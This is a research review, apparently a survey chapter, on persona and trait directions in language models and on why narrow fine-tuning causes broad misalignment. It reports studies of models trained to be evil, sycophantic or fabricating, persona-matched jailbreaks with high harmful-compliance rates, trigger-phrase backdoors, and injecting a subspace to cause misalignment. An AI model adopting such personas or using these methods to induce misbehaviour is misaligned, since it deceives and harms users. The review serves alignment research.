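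Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, with the axis from their chat versions, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant led to more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. The models also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) takes this as evidence that the axis comes from pretraining. Lu and colleagues conclude that it mainly does, but that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

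The other traits in these self-descriptions fit the human pattern less clearly. Gemma's included extraverted and neurotic traits less often, and Llama's included open traits less often. In people, agreeableness tends to go with extraversion and openness. A therapist or consultant might still be kind and reserved, so the model could have learned a professional type. The scoring may also have created some of the pattern, because it counted only the first three traits in each completion. A completion that began with "kind" and "helpful" had room for only one more.

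Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, give another reason to doubt that the axis simply compares one character with others, because they found that the model keeps much of the Assistant's character when it role-plays. They used SAEs to compare Gemma-3-4B-IT as the Assistant, as four role-play characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and as the author of stories. A latent that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every role-play character. Latents for the Assistant's traits were almost never active in the stories.

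Danilov and colleagues argue that role-play adds a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode. They identify it with two latents that were each active in fewer than 8% of Assistant samples but in more than 90% of samples for the janitor, the robot and the dog. Strengthening these latents makes the writing more literary, and weakening them brings back the Assistant's way of speaking. If the larger models work similarly, the Assistant Axis partly measures whether the model is performing or simply answering. Four characters are too few to show how much of the axis this mode explains, but it would account for the theatrical language at the far end.

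The Assistant direction also varies between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports an average cosine with the English direction of 0.918 for high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, and 0.713 for low-resource ones. Post-training mainly in English could cause this difference, but so could having too little pretraining text to learn about people from.

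### What models show by default

If post-training determines which traits belong to the Assistant, models from different developers should differ in the traits they show by default. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi examined 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait is steerable if it starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. It is intractable if it starts below 70 and steering barely raises it, or if the usual method fails to find a usable vector.

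| Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural | Steerable | Intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| General (19) | 3 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Elementary teaching (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Agentic (9) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The count for gpt-oss-20b leaves out evil because the model refused to write the examples needed to extract a vector for it. Zeng, Emami and Choi took an evil vector from a version fine-tuned to be amoral. When they added it to the original model, the model's evil score rose to as much as 62. Safety training had therefore made the model resist showing the trait, but it could still respond to the vector.

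The natural traits are mostly ones a developer would want. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the clinician traits desirable, including all six that both models showed by default, such as empathy and trustworthiness. All nine agentic traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The two models differed much more on the general traits, which include sarcasm and the Big Five. This fits the idea that post-training determines which traits a model shows by default, although the models also differ in size and design.

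Zeng, Emami and Choi also steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of the 19 general traits. In 40 of the 171 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when each was steered alone. These pairs include evil with angry and evil with sarcastic, which is surprising if the model represents a villain who is all three. But the vectors in these 40 pairs were more similar than average, and adding two similar vectors produces a larger vector, which may have damaged the text. Without a comparison with random vectors of the same size, the result is weak evidence against the character account.

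### The same trait in different characters

Researchers usually extract trait vectors from a model acting as some version of the Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that when researchers extracted them again while the model played other characters, the direction for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the character. The differences were consistent across traits and characters, and they corresponded to differences in how the model behaved when steered and in how well the directions detected the trait.

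This limits any claim that two traits are coupled in general. If a_P and b_P are the directions for two traits when the model plays character P, their overlap is

cos(a_P, b_P)

and this can be different for every P. Assertiveness might overlap with rudeness in a drill sergeant but not in a diplomat. It need not change, since a character that rotated all the trait directions in the same way would leave the angles between them as they were. To find out, researchers would have to measure the angles separately for each character. Until they do, an angle measured in the Assistant is evidence only about the Assistant, and fine-tuning that changes the character may change the angle too.

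Some representations carry over from one character to another. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction that predicts how much the Assistant prefers each one. An evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, but the direction's predictions for that persona had a correlation of 0.243 with its preferences. This correlation is weak, but we would expect a negative one if the direction represented only the Assistant's preferences. Steering with the direction also controlled the choices of all six other personas they tested.

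Steering open-ended answers with this direction made the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but didn't measurably change how evil the Assistant was. The direction is therefore linked to evil behaviour in one character but not in another. The mixed account would predict this if characters share a mechanism for preferring things, and the character determines what the model prefers.

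### Training on a character's answers

Another way to study whole characters is to train a model on answers written in a character's voice. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took user questions about health, careers and cars from Wang and colleagues. They had GPT-5 write 6,000 answers on each subject as each of three characters: an evil assistant, a sycophantic one and one that makes things up. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these answers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned both models on Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice.

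The evil answers made both models much more misaligned, while the incorrect advice had almost no effect on misalignment. The incorrect advice did lower scores on a general knowledge test, which the evil answers barely changed. Su and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment comes from learning a character rather than learning errors.

GPT-5 was instructed to write openly malicious answers, so the evil answers directly demonstrate the behaviour that the test measures. The malice spread from health questions to other subjects, which shows that one trait can generalise but not that training on one trait changes another. The near-zero result for incorrect advice is unusual, since other researchers have made both families of models misaligned by training them on bad advice. Part of the difference may be that Su and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent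 to harm or promoted something illegal or unethical.

They found stronger signs of coupling when they tested the models with jailbreaks that matched each character's manner.

| Training data | Llama: harmful instructions given | Qwen: harmful instructions given |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 76% | 81% |
| Sycophantic | 56% | 45% |
| Made-up answers | 72% | 81% |

Before fine-tuning, none of these rates was above 1%. It makes sense that a sycophantic model would comply with harmful requests, but it is less obvious why a model trained to invent facts would. Both kinds of training may have weakened the Assistant role, which includes refusing harmful requests.

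In another experiment, the traits stayed separate. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 ordinary examples and 500 in which a trigger phrase preceded the question and the answer showed one of the bad characters. The trigger sharply increased that character's trait but left the other two low. If the trigger had selected a generally bad character, the other two would probably have increased at least somewhat.

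Su and colleagues also measured activations in the Qwen models trained on health questions. Evil answers moved the activations further along the evil persona vector than incorrect advice did, and successful jailbreaks moved them further than failed requests did. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. A harmful answer and a refusal are different texts, so their activations would probably differ along this vector even if it didn't affect which one the model gave.

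## Removing and injecting a shared subspace

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that deleting a direction associated with misalignment greatly reduces the bad behaviour, even in models other than the one the direction came from. This suggests that the direction helps cause the behaviour rather than only accompanying it. Researchers later found a similar subspace in a model that had not yet been fine-tuned to misbehave, and used it both to prevent and to cause misalignment. Broad misalignment therefore seems to depend on a small part of the residual stream, but it is much less clear that this part represents a character.

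### One direction in several misaligned models

Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one chat model on different narrow datasets and computed a misalignment direction for each copy from differences between average activations. According to Nadaf, who reviews their results, the cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Deleting one model's direction at every layer cut that model's misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%, and deleting it at a single layer cut the rate to 4%. Deleting the same direction in models trained on other data removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

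The agreement may depend on the datasets having a similar format. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with models trained on code. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical advice as programming tasks produced a direction whose cosine with the original was only 0.46.

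When Li and colleagues deleted the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, the model's misalignment rate rose from 4.48% to 15.28%. Deleting the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%. They did not compare this with deleting a random direction, so the reason for the rise is unclear. But if insecure code and bad medical advice both activated the same villain persona along the same direction, deleting the insecure-code direction should have lowered the rate too.

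### The inference and accumulation accounts

Soligo and colleagues took their directions from models that were already misaligned, so they couldn't show whether the directions existed before fine-tuning. Nadaf looked for a subspace in the original model to test two explanations of why narrow training has broad effects.

According to the inference account, bad training data is evidence about its author. The model uses its representation of that author on every subject, so training it on reckless financial advice also makes its medical advice reckless.

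On the accumulation account, the weight changes that serve the narrow task happen to affect unrelated behaviour too, and these side effects add up.

The two accounts make different predictions:

- **Timing:** On the inference account, the link between subjects exists before fine-tuning. On the accumulation account, fine-tuning produces it.
- **Blocking:** If the model relies on one representation of the author, blocking that representation should prevent broad misalignment. If side effects accumulate in many places, blocking a few directions should do little.
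- **Variety:** Someone who gives reckless advice on four subjects is more clearly a reckless person than someone who does so on one. The inference account therefore predicts that a fixed amount of bad data does more damage when it covers more subjects.

### Finding the subspace before fine-tuning

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answer 12 questions on each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sport and code. The model then read each of its answers twice, after two different descriptions of the author. One described, for example, "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and the other a writer who is careful and helpful. For each answer, Nadaf computed

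δ = (mean activation after the reckless description) − (mean activation after the careful description)

The answer was identical both times, token for token, so δ reflects what the model had been told about the author. Unlike an ordinary persona vector, δ can't capture differences in length or warmth between two sets of responses.

With 12 questions and 24 layers, each subject gave 288 of these differences. Nadaf kept the four perpendicular directions that best summarised them, which gave one four-dimensional subspace per subject. The overlap between two such subspaces is

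overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

where the θs are the angles between the subspaces, matched up from the closest pair of directions to the furthest. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. Across the six pairs of subjects, the average was 0.513, which is 657 times as large.

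That ratio overstates the result, because random subspaces are a weak comparison. Large overlaps seem to be common for subspaces found by this method. Nadaf built topic subspaces the same way, by varying how the system prompt framed the subject, and their average overlap was 0.455, nearly 600 times chance. Subspaces for writing style, such as formal versus casual, overlapped even more, at 0.801.

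A better check tests whether the persona subspace is just a style subspace. Nadaf combined the four subjects into one eight-dimensional subspace for each kind of contrast and measured the overlaps between these subspaces. The persona subspace had an overlap of 0.182 with style and 0.097 with topic, so most of it lies outside both. The overlap with style is still well above the 0.002 or so expected by chance, and a reckless author may well write a little differently from a careful one.

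### Ablation and injection

For the interventions, Nadaf used a version of the persona subspace with up to four dimensions at each of three layers. Nadaf ablated this subspace throughout fine-tuning on risky financial advice, then stopped before testing, so the test measured what the model had learned while the subspace was ablated.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same intervention with random directions | No intervention |
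|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Ablation after fine-tuning | 17.7% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Injection into the untouched model | up to 45.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Removal from weight updates | 26.6% | not tested | 26.7% |

None of the 2,100 answers was misaligned after training with the ablation. The result was almost the same when training lasted twice as long and when Nadaf used dangerous advice about extreme sports. By contrast, misalignment returned with longer training when Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised changes in chosen latents instead of deleting a whole subspace.

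To inject misalignment, Nadaf added the subspace's leading direction to the untouched model's residual stream. The misalignment rate was 0.3% when the added vector was 15% as long as a typical residual stream vector, 19.8% at 25% and 45.4% at 30%. At least 98% of the answers were coherent at these lengths, but almost all were incoherent at 50%. The injection can therefore produce more misalignment than the fine-tuning did, without any bad training data.

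Ablation was much less effective after fine-tuning, removing only 36% of the misalignment. The fine-tuned model may produce misaligned answers partly through other mechanisms, or ablating at three layers may be too weak. Soligo and colleagues removed about three quarters of one model's misalignment by ablating at a single layer, using a direction taken from the misaligned model itself. The models and tests differ, but this result suggests that fine-tuning adds something important outside the original subspace.

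The last row of the table is harder to explain. Nadaf deleted the subspace from the gradients of the matrices that write to the residual stream, so that training couldn't change what they wrote along the subspace. This had no effect on misalignment. Perhaps the changed weights write something else, which later layers then turn into activity in the subspace. This fits a result from Soligo and colleagues, who used a rank-1 adapter to make a model misaligned and found that the direction the adapter wrote along had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction.

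This may also be why editing the weights after training failed. Nadaf found that only 0.3% of a misaligned model's weight change lay along the persona directions, and that subtracting this part did not reduce misalignment.

### How well the results fit the two accounts

Most of these results favour the inference account. The subspace existed before fine-tuning, ablating it prevented broad misalignment, and injecting it was enough to produce misalignment. If broad misalignment were the sum of many scattered side effects, a few directions would probably not matter so much.

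The evidence about variety is weaker. Nadaf kept the amount of bad data fixed and compared training on one subject with training on four. After training on all four, 26.9% of answers were misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects, but this gap could easily have arisen by chance. Training on only code and finance gave 41.0%.

The log-probability of misaligned answers, a more sensitive measure, rose by 128.2 with bad data on four subjects and by 115.2 with equally varied harmless data. The increase from bad data was larger than Nadaf would have expected from adding four separately trained adapters together, but it was smaller than expected when the measure also accounted for how probable the aligned answers became.

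The large increase from harmless data fits the accumulation account better, because harmless answers give the model no reason to infer a bad author. In Nadaf's measurement of the first training step, harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did. Nadaf concludes that the model infers something about the author, but that this inference adds only a small effect to a large general drift.

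Some evidence for the inference account doesn't count against separate circuits. Nadaf's results count against a link that arises only in fine-tuning, but pretraining could have left an accidental overlap between separate circuits, and ablating or injecting that overlap could have the same effects.

### What the ablation may have removed

The biggest problem with Nadaf's ablation is that the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Nadaf had decided in advance that the model should still give reckless financial advice almost as often as it did without the ablation. Instead, the rate fell from 90.2% to zero.

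An experiment on trait coupling should let the first trait increase and check whether the others still follow. In Nadaf's experiment, the first trait never appeared, so the result can't show whether the others would have followed. Nadaf acknowledges that the ablation may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. Asking the ablated model to write as a bad author could test this, but Nadaf did not do so.

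In a related experiment, Nadaf stopped fine-tuning from changing the weights along directions that misaligned fine-tunes share. This reduced misalignment slightly but sharply reduced the model's ability to portray a bad author. Blocking random directions left that ability intact. The ablation could easily have reduced the same ability.

A model trained on harmless advice kept its task under the same ablation, but this is weak evidence because Nadaf scored the harmless and harmful tasks with the same alignment ratings. Any intervention that makes all answers better aligned will therefore appear to preserve a harmless task and destroy a harmful one.

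The comparison with random directions also has a weakness. The model uses the persona subspace much more than the random subspace with the same number of dimensions, so ablating another heavily used subspace might also have disrupted the training. Nadaf did not test this or measure the ablated model's general abilities, although its answers were more coherent than the misaligned model's.

The subspace also overlaps with the Assistant direction from Lu and colleagues, with an average cosine of 0.565, so the ablation might have worked by changing how the model plays the Assistant. But when Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to the Assistant direction and repeated the experiment, misalignment still fell to zero. The overlap still leaves the subspace's origin uncertain, because Nadaf extracted it from a post-trained model, and post-training could have created or sharpened it. All the experiments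 also used a single model.

### Misalignment without a return to the base model

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied larger models, mainly the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B. They first asked whether fine-tuning misaligns a model by strengthening a persona direction ("amplification") or by undoing its alignment training ("erosion").

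They measured the change Δ in a model's average activations after fine-tuning and compared it with two directions. The alignment direction A points from the base model to the chat model, so a negative cosine between Δ and A means fine-tuning moved the model back towards the base model. The persona direction P is the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones.

All four fine-tuned versions of the chat model had moved back towards the base model by about the same amount, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80, whether the code was secure or insecure. Only the models trained on insecure code with LoRA had moved towards the persona direction, with cosines of 0.11 to 0.15, and only these models became misaligned. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so erosion and amplification are different changes. A large amount of erosion did not cause misalignment by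 itself.

Part of this result follows from the method. Drake and Eberstadt took the persona direction from their misaligned LoRA models, so we should expect those models to have moved along it. The evidence against erosion doesn't have this problem, because the models that stayed aligned had moved just as far back towards the base model.

To test whether the direction causes misalignment, the researchers extracted it from one model and injected it into another that shared only its pretraining. On average, 2.83% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small and rests on three training runs, because a fourth produced only one misaligned answer, which was not enough to define a direction.

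They could also detect the direction in the base model, before any chat training. It is less clear whether the direction can cause misbehaviour there. Steering the base model mostly made its answers incoherent, but in a later test with adjusted steering strengths it did give misaligned answers, while two instruction-tuned models were resistant.

### Directions that are only partly shared

Ablation had a larger effect than the transplant. Drake and Eberstadt took a model misaligned by bad medical advice and deleted its own persona direction in a group of layers, which reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Deleting a random direction, or one taken from a model trained on insecure code, had no such effect. So a direction from one fine-tune doesn't always suppress misalignment in another, although it did for Soligo and colleagues.

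The high cosines in earlier work may also overstate how much these directions have in common. A model's activations vary far more along some directions than others, so two directions estimated from the same model can look similar just because both have large components along the most variable ones. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by rescaling the activation space (whitening). The cosine between the financial and sports directions then fell from 0.57 to 0.04.

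| Pair of training subjects | Cosine after whitening |
|---|---|
| Code, medical | 0.27 |
| Medical, financial | 0.12 |
| Code, sports | 0.11 |
| Medical, sports | 0.10 |
| Financial, sports | 0.04 |
| Code, financial | 0.03 |

For comparison, repeated training on the same code produced directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the persona is a partly shared subspace in which each dataset mostly uses its own direction. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found low cosines between misalignment directions from different domains. If these directions represent characters, there seem to be several, with a little in common. Separate mechanisms with a small overlap would also produce the same cosines.

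### Why the training method matters

Training on the same insecure code had different effects depending on the method Drake and Eberstadt used. With LoRA, 3.41% of the chat model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.34% after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Among LoRA models, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. The higher-rank models generally learned to write more insecure code, so a failure to learn the task does not explain their lower rate of misalignment.

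Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. Strengthening an existing bad persona takes less capacity and still makes insecure code somewhat more probable. With enough capacity, the model can learn the skill directly, without the persona. In support of this, they found that moving the original chat model along the persona direction made the insecure code easier to predict, while moving the fully fine-tuned model the same way made almost no difference.

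The simplest inference account doesn't easily explain this. The training examples contain the same evidence about their author whichever method the experimenters use, so on that account the model should draw the same conclusion. The link between bad code and other bad behaviour may exist in the model even if some kinds of training don't use it.

The pattern doesn't hold for all data or all models. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned, and Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by full fine-tuning on insecure code. More openly harmful data also didn't always cause more misalignment. The extreme sports advice was the most openly harmful of the four datasets, but in single training runs it produced only 6.4% misaligned answers, compared with 21.7% for the medical advice. A model might infer that the sports advice comes from a thrill-seeker and the medical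 advice from someone more sinister, but no one has tested this.

When Drake and Eberstadt described the insecure code during training as a legitimate security exercise, misalignment fell from 4.75% to zero, which also fits the inference account well. The intervention resembles the educational control in the original work on insecure code. However, the model also learned to write less insecure code, so weaker learning may explain part of the drop.

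### Steering away from the persona during training

Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while steering it away from a bad persona. This roughly doubled the misalignment rate, though it might be expected to protect the model. The rate rose from 24.0% to 51.2% in the first training run, and from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs. Steering in random directions lowered it to between 15.5% and 19.4%.

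Their explanation is that training compensates for the steering. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4) and the persona direction is (1, 0). Steering with a strength of −5 gives (−2, 4). If a positive first number helps the model predict the bad advice, training will change the weights to add back what the steering subtracted. Once the steering stops, those changes move the model further towards the persona than ordinary training would have. Ablation gives (0, 4) whatever the first number was, so increasing that number doesn't improve the prediction.

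Nadaf argues that this difference between steering and ablation explains why one raised misalignment and the other prevented it. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in model size, data and training method. Drake and Eberstadt did not run the most direct comparison, which would have been to ablate the direction while training a model on medical advice.

They did use ablation while training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with LoRA. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they ablated a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random ablation. This is better evidence about coupling than Nadaf's ablation, because the narrow behaviour mostly survived while the broad misbehaviour fell, although it comes from a single training run.

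### What necessity and sufficiency prove

Researchers often describe ablation as testing whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour, and injection as testing whether it is sufficient. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that even if changing one set of components is enough to produce a behaviour, other pathways may be equally able to produce it.

The two tests can also give conflicting results. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examined directions linked to a model declining to answer because it lacks knowledge. In Llama, adding the direction was nearly enough to make the model decline, but removing it from the relevant token barely reduced this behaviour. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Strong steering can push activations far outside their usual range and trigger processes the model wouldn't normally use. Nadaf's injections were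 weaker than the steering in that work, but they could still have had this effect.

Danilov and colleagues note that ablation can understate a feature's importance, because other features may carry the same information or the model may recover it from another token. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) explains that even when ablation removes a behaviour, it doesn't identify what information the model has lost. Nadaf's subspace, for example, could represent a reckless author, or just the expectation that the next piece of advice will be harmful.

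These results are also hard to use to explain coupling because Soligo and colleagues, Nadaf, and Drake and Eberstadt all measured misalignment mainly as a single rate. The EMERGE results showed that models with the same rate can differ in how much they deceive, flatter or insult people, so we don't know whether injecting the subspace raised all these traits or mainly one or two.

Even if injecting a shared direction raised all the traits, separate mechanisms could each be responding to it. A better test would ablate the subspace and then try to train each trait separately. If the traits depend entirely on a shared character, none of them should be easy to train. If the character only selects behaviour that separate mechanisms carry out, training one trait should still work but should no longer produce the others. The insecure-code ablation and the penalty used by Ustaomeroglu and Qu are small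 steps towards this test. In both cases the model largely kept the narrow behaviour while broad misalignment fell, which is closer to what the mixed account predicts.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) examines which components produce activity along the shared direction, and reports that some of the same attention heads help produce it in three misaligned fine-tunes.

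## Tracing the components behind a shared direction

Two misaligned models can share a direction in the residual stream without sharing the components that produce it, because the stream contains only the sum of the components' outputs. If one attention head in the first model adds (4, 0), and two heads in the second add (2, 1) and (2, −1), both streams move by (4, 0), and ablating the direction would have the same effect on both. A shared direction also doesn't show whether one mechanism or several respond to it. To find out, researchers have to trace which components write to the direction and which read from it, though so far they have mostly traced the ones that write to it.

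*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines a circuit as a small part of the model's network of components that is responsible for a particular behaviour. The components are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and two are linked if the output of one can affect the other. The standard way to find the important components is activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on an input that brings out the behaviour and on a similar input that doesn't, copies a component's output from one run into the other, and measures how much the behaviour changes.

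### Three heads in three misaligned models

Haseeb and Tahir used activation patching between models instead of between inputs. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they computed a direction v by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned answers to the same 50 prompts. They then gave a prompt to both the original model and the copy, put one head's output from the copy into the original, and measured

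R = cos(h_patched, v) − cos(h_original, v)

where h is the residual stream at layer 23, at the last token of the prompt. A high R means that the head moves the stream towards misalignment before the model has written anything.

Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 heads this way. Three heads, one in layer 18 and two in layer 21, were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were unrelated, we would expect about 0.001 heads on all three lists. But the copies had the same starting model and nearly the same training recipe, and a head with a strong influence on layer 23 might rank highly whatever the fine-tuning data. They report no ranking for a fourth copy, which they trained on good medical advice, so we can't tell how many of these heads would rank highly after any fine-tuning on advice.

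To test the effect on behaviour, the researchers replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model while the copy wrote its answers. This removes only the changes that came with fine-tuning, so the heads still function as they did before it.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
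| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, and their column is an average over ten sets. Replacing the top five heads removed about three quarters of the misalignment in the financial and sports models, but only about two fifths in the medical one. It didn't make the answers less coherent. Patching the five heads into the original model moved its residual stream along the misalignment direction about half as far as fine-tuning had for finance and sports, but only about a fifth as far for medicine. The rest could come from other heads or from MLP blocks, which Haseeb and Tahir did not rank.

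If the three shared heads do the same job in each copy, their outputs should be interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir transplanted these outputs from one copy to another and measured how strongly the second copy preferred misaligned answers to aligned ones. On their scale, 0 means the transplant worked no better than the original model's outputs, and 1 means it worked as well as the copy's own. The averages for the six pairings ranged from 0.59, for medical outputs in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports outputs in the medical model, so the heads are at least partly interchangeable. However, the test used fixed answers written by the medical model, so it doesn't show that a transplant would have the same effect on what a copy writes itself.

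Both tests used only nine prompts, and the transplant results ranged from 0.02 to 2.73 across prompts. Such variation seems common. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that a component's measured effect can change greatly from one input to another.

A head's output can also change because its input has changed, even if training didn't change the head. The three heads might only pass on a change that starts earlier, perhaps in a different place in each copy. The same heads also may not matter in models with separate pretraining. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares models trained from different random starts and reports that heads in the middle layers are the least similar across models, while the residual stream is comparatively stable. Two such models could easily have similar misalignment directions but use different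 heads to produce them.

Like the ablation experiments, this one measured misalignment only as a single rate. The results suggest that different bad lessons use some of the same heads, but they don't show whether those heads make a model both ruder and more deceptive.

### Three heads for six traits

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compared persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and helplessness, extracted from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In both models, the vectors changed direction sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) and stayed nearly constant afterwards.

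They then looked for the heads responsible. Let c_i be the difference between what head i adds to the residual stream when the model shows the trait and what it adds otherwise. The head's score is

s_i = c_i · (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H)

where H is the number of heads in the layer. The score is high if the head makes a large contribution in the same direction as the layer as a whole.

In each model, the same three heads scored highly for all six traits. Steering any one of them strengthened the traits, though the head with the largest effect varied by trait. In Qwen, Izawa and colleagues prompted the model to show a trait and then switched off the high-scoring heads in this layer and two others. The trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and general knowledge hardly changed. Switching off random heads did not have this effect.

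They mainly wanted to steer models without making the text incoherent. They suspected that steering the whole residual stream damages coherence because it also amplifies information unrelated to the trait. To test this, they calculated the average trait score a model could reach while its coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. For humour in Qwen, this was 17.8 with ordinary steering of the residual stream and 60.7 when they steered only the three heads. The heads were the best place to steer in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

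The three exceptions in Llama were strengthening evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the residual stream just after the attention layer worked better. Izawa and colleagues also found that strengthening harmful traits through the heads sometimes lowered scores for general knowledge and following instructions more than steering the residual stream did. They infer that harmful answers come from complex circuits that partly overlap with those for facts and following instructions, and aren't just a matter of style. They found heads of this kind in two larger models too, but spread over several layers.

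The six traits don't belong to any one character, since few people are both chronically helpless and full of passionate energy. The three heads serve all six traits, so they are more like a general channel for manner than the common cause that the character account predicts. Izawa and colleagues call them "Style Modulation Heads". Because the vectors come from prompted role-play, the heads may also partly carry the prompt's instruction to the response, and a model misaligned by fine-tuning has no such instruction.

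*Tracing the Persona Circuit* describes a process that a channel like this would fit naturally. When a model plays a role, it first gathers clues about the character, then combines them into a stable intention, and finally turns that intention into words. All characters could share the components for the first two steps but need different ones for the third.

### Large components overlap more than small ones

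Murugan's *Persona Subgraphs* seems to contradict Izawa and colleagues. Murugan traced eight personas in Gemma-2-2B using SAE latents and found that the personas shared only 21.3% of these latents on average. The latents specific to one persona were mostly in layers 21 to 24, near the end of the model, and strengthening them changed the model's behaviour. This looks like good evidence that each persona has its own circuit.

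The two results are compatible because circuit overlap depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani traced circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much as removing the task's own circuit. The gap was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the tracing method. When the parts were single neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points. A model can therefore use the same heads and blocks for unrelated tasks without solving them in the same way.

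This makes a shared head weak evidence for a shared character. Using different neurons or latents is also weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because they vary so much between examples of the same task. The neurons that recurred in at least half the examples of a task made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. SAE latents were only slightly more consistent in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them.

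The tracing method also affects which circuit is found. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of 0.23, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical circuits. When one of these methods was applied to different tasks, the circuits had an overlap of 0.56.

Haseeb and Tahir avoided part of this problem by restoring the heads' original outputs instead of deleting them, so a fall in misalignment can't simply mean the model lost a general ability. They still need to show that the heads' changed outputs matter more for misalignment than for other things the model learned in fine-tuning. Their only check on abilities was 30 mathematics questions, and replacing the heads changed each score by at most one question.

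### Why training finds the general solution

Shared components might explain why misalignment spreads so easily. A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, but it usually becomes more broadly misaligned. Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). They found the general one much easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights greatly lowers the training loss, and stable if it survives small disturbances to the weights.

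Zhang and colleagues looked for a training run that learned risky financial advice at least as well as another run but stayed better aligned on other subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the advice many times, varying how the size of the training steps changed over the run. The differences they found were small, and shrank as they tested the models on more questions.

This search varied only the step-size schedule, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a penalty on latents to show that narrower solutions exist. The general solution therefore seems to be the one training reaches most easily, but not the only one.

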